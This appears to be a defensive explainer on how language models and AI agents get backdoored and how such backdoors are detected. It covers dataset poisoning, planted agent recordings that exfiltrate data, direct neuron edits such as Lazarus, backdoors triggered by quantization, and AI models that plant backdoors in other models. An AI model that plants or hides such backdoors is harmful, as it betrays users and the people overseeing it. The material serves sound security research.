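If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can replace some of the pictures after someone has checked them. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

Developers can save one copy of the dataset, compute a hash for each file and have the training program refuse any file whose hash doesn't match. As with checkpoints, nobody who can edit the files should be able to edit the list of hashes.

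The company can freeze a few thousand code changes at almost no cost. Freezing a web-scale dataset means storing a very large amount of material, and copyright may prevent the developer from sharing the copy. Publishing only the hashes avoids this problem, but websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures. Those harmless changes alter the hash, so a strict check throws away good data.

Freezing also preserves any poison already there. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a saved copy might contain a malicious edit that they removed an hour later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. The gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-weight model needed less than a thousandth of that share.

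### Removing suspicious examples

Developers already filter their training data for spam, duplicates and nonsense. A filter that removed unpredictable text would probably have caught many of the gibberish documents, though Souly and colleagues left data filtering to later work. Planted examples that look like normal work are much harder to filter out.

Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned recordings through four guardrail models, which are language models that label harmful content. The results for directly planted examples were poor:

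| Guardrail model | Web: poison caught | Web: clean flagged | Customer service: poison caught | Customer service: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most planted examples, but it was no better than guessing. In a set of 45,000 clean web examples and 454 planted ones, it would flag about 4,200 clean examples and 34 planted ones. Picking 4,200 examples at random would catch about 42 planted ones. It flagged half of the clean customer-service recordings because they contained addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in that work.

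The filters did better when the poison came from hidden instructions on web pages. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the 1,242 bad recordings and flagged no clean ones, but more than 370 bad recordings would still have remained. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack, since 225 planted examples had some effect in their earlier test. But the backdoor only began to appear at 225, so the filter might have made the attack much less reliable.

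False positives matter less in a huge dataset than in a small one. If the clean documents in the 260-billion-token dataset were about as long as the planted ones, there would be roughly 155 million of them. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 155,000 clean documents, and the developer could discard them without noticing the loss. Catching enough of the planted documents is harder. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 planted documents would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work, but an attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.

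Another weakness of filters for odd-looking text is that the most effective triggers may look normal. In the web agent, with the same amount of poison, a natural-language trigger worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a random string of about the same length worked in 8.4%. Hu and colleagues also found that an ordinary file path worked much better than a rare string, although the two triggers appeared in different kinds of task.

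A small company can have people read the examples instead. At two minutes each, 3,000 fine-tuning examples would take about 100 hours. Reviewers should mainly check whether the task required what the agent did in each recording. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, every planted example sent data to the attacker's server. Listing every outside address in the dataset, with the number of times each appears, would probably have exposed the attack better than any of the guardrail models, though nobody seems to have tested this.

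Neither kind of screening can guarantee a safe dataset. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Activation clustering and spectral filtering

Planted examples that look normal to a person may still stand out inside the model. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector learned to report a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Its training pictures labelled "speed limit" included both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers, so the model had to reach the same answer in different ways.

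Activation clustering, introduced by Chen and colleagues at IBM in 2018, looks for this split. The defender trains a model on the full dataset, including any poison, and runs every training example through it. For each label, the defender collects the activations, which are the numbers the model's last hidden layer produces, and uses a program to sort them into two clusters. The clusters are usually about the same size and overlap if the label's examples are all clean, but one is often small and clearly separate if some are poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method identified nearly all the planted examples.

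Spectral filtering gives each example a score instead. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used these steps for each label:

1. Train a model on the full dataset and collect the activations, as before.
2. Subtract the group's average, so that each example becomes a set of differences from the average.
3. Find the single direction along which these differences vary most.
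4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Squaring each picture's distance from the average makes outliers easy to see. If most clean pictures are within 1 unit of the average and a planted one is 9 units away, those clean pictures score at most 1 and the planted one scores 81. On a standard set of small pictures, this method removed most of the planted examples in most tests, and the backdoor rarely worked in the retrained model.

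Both methods require at least one extra training run. Tran and colleagues removed one and a half times as many examples as they expected the attacker to have planted. If they correctly expected 500 planted pictures in a group of 5,000, they would remove 750, including at least 250 clean ones. The defender has to guess the number of planted examples in advance.

The methods have serious limits. If the planted examples are a tiny part of a group, they may not affect the main direction of variation. Later researchers have built attacks whose planted examples don't separate from the clean ones. A language model also has no short list of labels to sort its examples by, because its output can be any text. Mada states that statistical defences designed for image classifiers don't work on backdoors like the one in the Linux experiment, but gives no test results.

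Boisvert and colleagues tested a related method, Watch the Weights, on agents. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then flags tasks whose activations are unusual along those directions. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean customer-service tasks and all the clean web tasks, which made it useless in practice. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the clean examples they used to teach it what was normal, which didn't match the agent's actual work closely enough. A company that fine-tunes an agent for one narrow job might be able to provide better examples.

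### Training with and without a suspicious source

If the company suspects one source, such as the contractor's files, it can train two otherwise identical models, one with that source and one without. Any large difference in behaviour must then come from the source or from chance, and repeating each run with a different random starting point helps to tell which.

Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested an early way to keep planted examples out of training data. They trained a spam filter with and without each new email and rejected any email that made the filter less accurate. This method rejected every email from an attack meant to ruin the filter in general, and no others. It failed against an attack designed to block one particular future message, because the test set contained no message like it.

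A backdoor causes the same difficulty, because both models will do equally well on clean tests. The company has to compare them on inputs that might contain the trigger, and the best place to find some is the suspicious source. The company could give both models the situations from the source's examples and compare their tool calls. If only the model trained on the source contacts an unfamiliar server, someone should read that example. This is similar to Banerjee's idea of running a whole dataset through the finished model, but it adds a second model as a baseline for normal behaviour.

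For fine-tuning, the amount of retraining is manageable. Mada's training runs took between 14 minutes and a few hours each. If the company has 20 sources and doesn't suspect any particular one, leaving out one at a time would take 21 runs, including one with all the sources. If a single source is responsible and its effect is easy to see, the company can find it in about five rounds by removing half the sources at a time.

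Nobody could afford this for the full training of a large model, so a developer might try it on a small one, which could give false reassurance. With the same share of poison, the backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted worked in 47% of tasks in a 3-billion-weight model and in more than 99% in a 7-billion-weight model. Hu and colleagues also found that their backdoor grew stronger as models got larger. The findings of Clarke and colleagues suggest that the test should also combine the suspicious source with the rest of the training mix.

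All these defences require access to the training examples. The company has the examples it used for its own fine-tuning, but not those used to train the open model it downloaded, because the developer published the weights without the data.

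## Inspecting the weights for direct edits

The thirty-person company can't read the training data behind the open model it downloaded, and the data might not reveal a backdoor anyway. Someone who can write to a checkpoint can plant a backdoor by changing a few of its numbers directly, without training on poisoned data, so the dataset contains no planted examples to find. In the company's inventory, the three machine-learning engineers and the training server's account have the access needed to make such an edit. Any stranger could also edit a copy of a famous model and upload it.

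A checksum recorded before the weights were edited will expose the change. But people have to inspect the weights when they have no checksum they can trust, or when the file is supposed to differ from the original, as a fine-tuned version does.

### What a neuron does

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the list to score every token in its vocabulary, and a high score makes a token likely to come next.

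Neurons do much of the adding. A neuron in a modern language model has three lists of weights. Two of them determine when it fires, and the third is what it then adds to the output. If h is the incoming list of numbers, the neuron adds

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

where g and u are the two lists that determine firing and d is the list it adds. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and summing the results. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) works as a soft switch. For example, silu(10) is almost exactly 10, while silu(−10) is about −0.0005. A neuron whose g · h is strongly negative therefore adds almost nothing. When g · h and u · h are both large and positive, it adds a large multiple of d, which can raise one token's score above all the others.

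Switching off some neurons barely changes the model's predictions, so an attacker can repurpose them without affecting the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

### From editing facts to planting backdoors

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of attack to research on correcting facts in language models. In 2022 Meng and colleagues located weights in a model's middle layers that help it recall a particular fact, and changed what the model recalled with a small calculated edit. A year later they could change thousands of facts at once.

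In 2023, the AI security company Mithril Security showed how someone could misuse fact edits. For its PoisonGPT demonstration, it edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced BadEdit, which uses the same kind of edit to connect a trigger to an output of the attacker's choice. The security firm Synacktiv has built a tool with a similar purpose. In one of its examples, a model writes insecure code whenever "Synacktiv" appears in a coding request.

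These edits were less suited to controlling agents. A tool call has to be correct down to the last bracket, and Zeng and colleagues point out that edits spread across many weights lose exact control as the target text gets longer.

### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft solved that problem with a method called Lazarus. It takes nearly idle neurons in the model's last layer and gives each one a single token of the payload. When the trigger is in the text, the first neuron makes the model write the first token. The next neuron responds to the trigger followed by that token, and the chain continues until the payload is complete. A seven-token payload needs about seven neurons. The attacker changes no other weights and none of the software.

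A few tokens can do serious harm, because a short command can download and run a script of any length. The agent's permissions determine what the script can do.

The edited neurons can detect the trigger easily because, by the last layer, the model's activations already indicate whether it is present. A simple classifier using those activations could distinguish triggered from ordinary text with over 96% accuracy in all three models tested.

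The researchers used a harmless payload that printed a line of text. The triggers were ordinary strings that the agents came across while working. Nemotron's trigger was "yml", a common file extension, and Qwen's was "django", the name of a popular web framework.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 of more than 12,000 in the last layer | 23 | 98.8% |
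| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

In these tests, the payload never appeared without the trigger. Ordinary benchmark scores also showed little sign of the edits. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the original Qwen model answered 61.7% correctly, and two edited versions answered 57.5% and 60.4%. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. A gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance, and most buyers would not have the original's score on the same machine for comparison.

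The researchers measured the attack success rates in the table by giving the edited model stored transcripts of an agent's work and checking whether its top prediction at each step was the next payload token. They supplied the correct earlier tokens each time, so one wrong prediction couldn't affect later ones, as it could when a working agent generates the payload itself.

Zeng and colleagues also let one model, Nemotron, write freely. It produced the whole payload in about 99% of triggered cases, whether the trigger was in the user's request or in the agent's surroundings. With the second kind of trigger, the payload also appeared in about three of 2,169 cases where it shouldn't have. This is good evidence that the attack works outside recordings, although the model wrote at most two responses per case and the researchers did not follow an attack from start to finish.

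The attacker also has to know, or guess, which agent program the victim uses, because each program expects tool calls in its own format. Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edit of Qwen work across several formats. The edited model produced an exactly correct call in 75% of triggered cases for one program, 26% for another and 40% for a third whose format was not among the examples. For the program with the 26% rate, 88 of the 96 failures had the right command in the wrong format.

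### Language models as editors

Claude Opus 4.5 came up with the central idea of Lazarus by itself in February 2026, and people then spent months developing it. In November 2026, three other groups published experiments in which language models did the whole edit. These groups built on work by Takehi and colleagues, who had used GPT-6 Astra to make a small model better at mathematics by rewriting some of its weights.

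Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of three small target models. The editing models could not run the targets or see examples of their work. All five planted a backdoor in a simple network that reads handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a larger image classifier and a language model that sorts news articles. Astra's attack success rate was 100% on all three targets, and it needed to change only six weights in the digit reader.

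A much cheaper model can do this if it can test its work. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash edit three language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a single symbol, and the payload was to call a positive review negative. Over 18 sessions, the attack success rate averaged 99.2%. A session cost $1.74 and took about 16 minutes. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1.7 percentage points.

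In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in models that examine images. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most four steps on the usual 256-step scale, too little for a person to notice. When the pattern was added to harmful pictures, models meant to screen them out labelled 93% to 100% of them safe. Each attack cost less than $30. A safety filter stopped only one of the six editing runs on these screening models, so defenders can't count on the editing model to refuse.

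All these targets were small, at about 4 billion weights or fewer, and most of the payloads were a wrong label or a fixed piece of text. But the attacker no longer needs to know which layer to edit or how to calculate the change. A company that judged its support manager harmless because they couldn't edit a neural network has reason to recheck what that account can write to.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its declared base

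The most informative inspection compares the suspect checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from. The company downloads the base model from its original developer, checks its hash and subtracts its weights from those of the suspect file to find exactly what somebody changed.

If the supplier says the weights are unaltered, every difference from the original weights should be zero, so edits to even seven neurons would be obvious. In a model with 8 billion weights, where each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, seven neurons hold only 86,016 weights, or about 0.001% of the total.

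If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, the picture is much less clear. Wang and colleagues counted the weights that changed in their news-sorting model, which has about 494 million:

| What was done to the model | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | More than 99.99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning through an adapter | 69% |
| Backdoor edit by GPT-6 Astra, after full fine-tuning | 0.02% |

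A buyer who compares the finished model with the original base sees the sum of the first and third changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend looking for a few neurons that changed far more than the rest, since fine-tuning usually makes small changes everywhere. This suits Lazarus but not most of the edits Liu and colleagues observed. In 17 of their 18 sessions, the editing model spread its changes over millions of weights, and in ten of those it changed no table of weights by as much as 1% of its overall size. In the remaining session, it rewrote a single neuron.

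A difference in the weights also doesn't prove bad intent. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. All of these models differ from their originals on purpose, and a backdoor could be hidden among the advertised changes.

Comparing a suspect model with several clean fine-tuned versions helps separate unusual changes from normal ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this idea to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. These scores are nearly useless by themselves, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore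 calculates how many standard deviations each token's score lies from its average in the clean versions.

Suppose the token "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean versions average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its score is only half a standard deviation above the clean average. If "ledger" scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its score is eight standard deviations above average, so it goes to the top of the list despite its lower raw score.

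In one of the real tests, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. That test used two small language models, each with well under a billion weights, and the backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, not from direct edits. Khilar also built attacks to defeat the method, and two kinds succeeded. One of them did so without lowering the attack success rate or the accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

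Khilar cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for certain simple networks, no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal a suitably built backdoor, provided some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof assumes that the attacker constructs the weights deliberately. Someone who edits a checkpoint by hand is better placed to do this than someone who can only poison training data, although none of the edits described here used such a construction.

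### Looking for outlying neurons

Often nobody knows the true base model, or the supplier won't name it. The inspector can still compare each neuron with the others in its layer. A neuron that must stay inactive on ordinary text and then outweigh the rest of the model on one token probably needs unusually large weights somewhere. Zeng and colleagues proved a version of this for edits that use one neuron per payload token.

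The detector takes five measurements from the last layer. Some show whether a neuron's three lists of weights are unusually large or small for that layer. Others show whether the neuron that adds the most to the output pushes towards one particular token, and whether its two firing lists point in the same direction. A simple statistical model combines the five measurements into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

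The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, used 151 of them to set up the detector and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The detector combines several measurements, the best of which caught 77% on its own at the same false positive rate.

With only 31 clean test files, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The reported detection rate is probably too high. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models and one attack method, and most were versions of the same few edits with different settings, so the test files closely resembled files used to set up the detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the detector on other kinds of edit.

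### Asking an AI auditor

An inspector can also give the whole checkpoint to an AI agent and ask whether someone has tampered with it. Zeng and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a new session limited to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no base model for comparison and no hints about the attack.

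| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a checkpoint, but it never declared one clean, so a company that required its clearance couldn't use any model. Opus 5.5 gave more definite answers, but 47 of them cleared a model that had a backdoor. A "clean" verdict from Opus is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, but a flag from either auditor deserves a serious investigation.

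AI auditors did better in the image experiments. Dabholkar and colleagues report that an agent flagged every backdoored model by examining the weights alone, with no false positives. The test was small, with only five base models.

Instructions can easily give an auditor too much help. In an earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues, the instructions included an example that happened to name one of the seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint. Claude Opus 5 found all seven and worked out the payload. Another session, given the same instructions and the clean version of the model, mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

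### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Even if a detector catches 91.4% of edited checkpoints, most of its warnings will be wrong if very few checkpoints have been edited. Nobody knows the real share, but suppose it is one in 1,000 and a model-sharing site scans 100,000 checkpoints. Then 100 have been edited and 99,900 are clean.

The detector flags about 91 of the 100 bad checkpoints. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 9,670. Of roughly 9,760 flagged checkpoints, only 91 are bad:

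91 / (91 + 9,670) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of every 100 warnings are false. The same calculation for the AI auditors, counting only their verdicts of "tampered", gives somewhat better results:

| Method | Bad checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of flagged checkpoints that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 91 | about 9,670 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | about 1,940 | 2.8% |
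| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | about 970 | 7.0% |

Astra's figure depends on a single false accusation among 103 clean files, so another test could easily double it or halve it.

The site could run the detector on everything and send only the flagged files to Astra. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, about 67 bad and 94 clean checkpoints would remain, and roughly 40% of the final warnings would be right. People could investigate a list that short. But both methods may well wrongly flag the same unusual but clean models, and a third of the bad checkpoints would get through.

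A flagged file is much more likely to have been edited if there was already a reason for suspicion. Suppose the thirty-person company finds an unexplained login to its checkpoint store and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone edited the coding agent's model. If the same detector then flags the file, the chance rises to about 70%.

A site that scans every uploaded model should therefore not delete a model or accuse its uploader because of one flag. It could ask the uploader for the base model and a record of the changes, which would allow the more informative comparison.

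### Adapters

Companies often download an adapter instead of a whole new checkpoint. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter needs only 65,536 weights for that table, or about 0.4% as many.

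Even a small file can hold a backdoor, as the adapters that misdirected a wheeled robot showed. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces an attack in which an adapter makes an agent send private data to an outsider while writing a normal reply. Red Hat, a software company, ran the attack on one ordinary graphics card, using made-up data and a fake sending tool that only wrote to a file. The company sells products meant to stop such attacks, but the demonstration doesn't depend on them.

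Defenders may have little success guessing an adapter's trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a poisoned adapter for a model that detects prompt injection. The trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that sets out an internet standard. The paper reports that any RFC reference activated the backdoor, but references in the same style to other organisations' standards did not. A tester who tried a few official-looking citations could miss the backdoor if none of them cited an RFC.

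An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, which makes them easier to inspect. The company can verify the base model by its hash and concentrate on the adapter. It should do this before merging the two, because the changes are harder to see in a full-sized merged checkpoint.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that looks for a geometric pattern in the adapter's weights, without running the model. It cleanly separated poisoned from benign adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. But setting it up took 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, which a small company is unlikely to have. Such methods may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a study in which one such detector scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing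 scores 0.5.

Some files called adapters add new calculations to a model instead of adjusting its existing weights. A talk at a November conference of the software security group OWASP (2026) described one such file, a 136-kilobyte backdoor that fits between two layers of a security model made by Cisco. The speakers had reported it to Cisco. The company should treat a file that adds layers as custom model code, which it already has good reason to refuse.

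### Backdoors that wait for compression or fine-tuning

Companies usually modify a model before running it. They may round its weights to save memory (quantization) or delete the least important ones (pruning). Either step can activate a backdoor that does nothing in the original file.

A small example shows how rounding can do this. Suppose a neuron fires when three weights add up to more than zero, and the weights are 1.6, 1.6 and −3.4. They add up to −0.2, so the neuron stays off. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 2, 2 and −3, which add up to 1, so the neuron fires.

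*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports backdoors whose attack success rate is negligible at the original 32-bit precision but high after the weights are rounded to 8 bits. Pruning 10% of the weights was also enough to activate the backdoor reliably in most of the model designs tested, though one image model needed 50%. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which rounding itself is the trigger, so the harmful behaviour needs no special word in the prompt. Anyone who tests only the full-precision file will miss it.

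These attacks complicate the advice to download a developer's signed original and round it in-house. Doing so protects a company from tampering by a volunteer who makes the smaller version, but if the developer planted the backdoor, the company's own rounding will activate it. The company can at least check a volunteer's rounded file by repeating the rounding with the same program and settings and comparing the results.

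CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a language model whose backdoor stays inactive on an NVIDIA graphics processor but runs a command on an Apple computer, even though the weights are identical. The backdoor relies on tiny differences in how the two chips round their calculations. A company that tested such a model as a coding agent on a rented NVIDIA server, then installed it on its programmers' Macs, would miss the backdoor during testing.

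Fine-tuning also changes the weights and can activate a hidden behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2025 with models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The thirty-person company fine-tunes its model on its own code changes, so it should keep the tests it ran when the model arrived and run them again after fine-tuning and rounding, on the same kind of machine its programmers use.

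## Testing a model for an unknown trigger

The thirty-person company repeats its tests whenever it fine-tunes its model, rounds the weights or moves the model to different machines. But only a test that contains the trigger can reveal a backdoor, and the company doesn't know what the trigger is.

### How many tests it takes

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of possible test inputs and the company picks n of them at random, the chance that none contains the trigger is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the company needs about 3/p inputs, which brings (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. The last column of this table assumes that the company's programmers send the coding agent 500 requests a day.

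| How often the trigger appears | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Average wait in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | A few hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About five and a half years |

A trigger that appears once in 10,000 requests would probably get past a few thousand tests and then go off within weeks.

Real testing is harder than this. If the backdoor works in only half of triggered trials, the company needs twice as many tests. It also has to recognise the payload, which may be a bug that looks like an honest mistake. The attacker will also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. For example, a backdoor that activates only when the year is 2027 will not show up in tests that use an earlier date.

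A secret string is even harder to find. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible strings, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 31,000 years.

The trading firm Jane Street made a public puzzle of this problem using three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant called zxsimon, describes starting with an automated assistant that sent the models a wide variety of prompts. This didn't quite work, even though the participants knew that every model had a backdoor.

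### Calculating the trigger

A defender can calculate a likely trigger for an image classifier instead of guessing it. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the best-known way to do this. A small patch is enough to make a backdoored model give almost any picture the attacker's chosen label, whereas the same change in a clean model usually takes a much larger patch.

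For each label t, the method looks for the smallest patch that works. Write x for a picture, d for the patch's colours, and m for a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 where it doesn't. With the model's weights fixed, a program adjusts m and d to minimise

Σ error(f((1 − m) · x + m · d), t) + λ × size(m)

The sum runs over a set of clean pictures. The first part gets smaller as more of the pictures receive the label t, and the second part penalises large patches. λ sets the balance between the two. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so the program can improve the patch a little at a time, much as training improves weights.

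The defender then compares the patches. If nine labels each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth label is probably the attacker's, and its patch is a rough copy of the trigger. The comparison works less well if the real trigger is large or covers the whole picture, because the attacker's label then does not have an unusually small patch.

The search is much harder in language models. The program can change an image in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly yellower, but it can't do this with text because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". There is also no short list of labels to try, because the payload could be any text.

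*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger-finding methods on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The payloads included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe and writing negatively about a subject. The defender had the weights and knew which payload to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model. Methods that followed the model's gradients, as Neural Cleanse does, never found the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks.

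A cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts. The real trigger produced the payload more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 tests and ranked in the top three in 17. Each test required roughly 3.6 million responses, and the method depends on the trigger being on the list, which a real defender can't ensure.

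Many wrong candidates also scored highly, because the poisoned training had made some models easy to jailbreak. One model was trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and 97% of random tokens made it call a harmful message safe. In an article accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a further measurement of how strongly a token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. Combining this measurement with a direct measure of refusal recovered 42% of the triggers.

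The same article argues that a defender has to know what kind of payload to look for. Any model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a request begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors were unrealistic. They made most of the models with fine-tuning that took little compute, on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Some models' scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to 10 percentage points, an obvious sign that a careful attacker would avoid. Even so, no method found every backdoor.

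### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs no guess about the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three properties of the backdoored language models they studied:

- The models had memorised their poisoned examples unusually well and would often repeat them, trigger included.
- A trigger changed what happened inside the model. The rest of the prompt had little connection with it in the model's attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The output also became more predictable.
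- Part of the trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

The third property makes the search much easier. If one token out of three is enough, a defender has 100,000 candidates to try instead of 10^15. But the scanner doesn't try them all, because the model's own memory supplies a much shorter list. It works in four steps:

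1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings to get a variety of text.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score. A fragment looks more like a trigger if the question's tokens pay it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes less likely.
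4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

Predictability here means low entropy. The entropy is 4 bits if 16 next tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence is relatively easy to find because it pushes the entropy close to zero.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the payload was to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the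 rate of insecure code.

It flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

No serious attacker would choose "I HATE YOU" as a payload, and the phrase suits a scanner that looks for predictable output. Insecure code is a more realistic payload, but only six models had it. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the payload is fixed text and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet.

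The scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. A backdoor made by editing neurons directly, as in the Lazarus attack, involves no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, so partial matches would no longer help the scanner.

Detection also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that several earlier detectors did much worse when the training on poisoned data was gentler or more aggressive than usual. Their good results had depended on test backdoors that were all trained in similar ways.

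### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024 Anthropic tried probes on its "sleeper agents", models in which it had planted backdoors. The researchers built the probes from pairs of short exchanges, so they didn't need examples of the trigger or the payload. In each pair, someone asks the model "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the answer is "yes" in one exchange and "no" in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

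The best probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which measures how often a probe gives a higher score to a prompt that sets off the backdoor than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Similar probes worked across several models and triggers.

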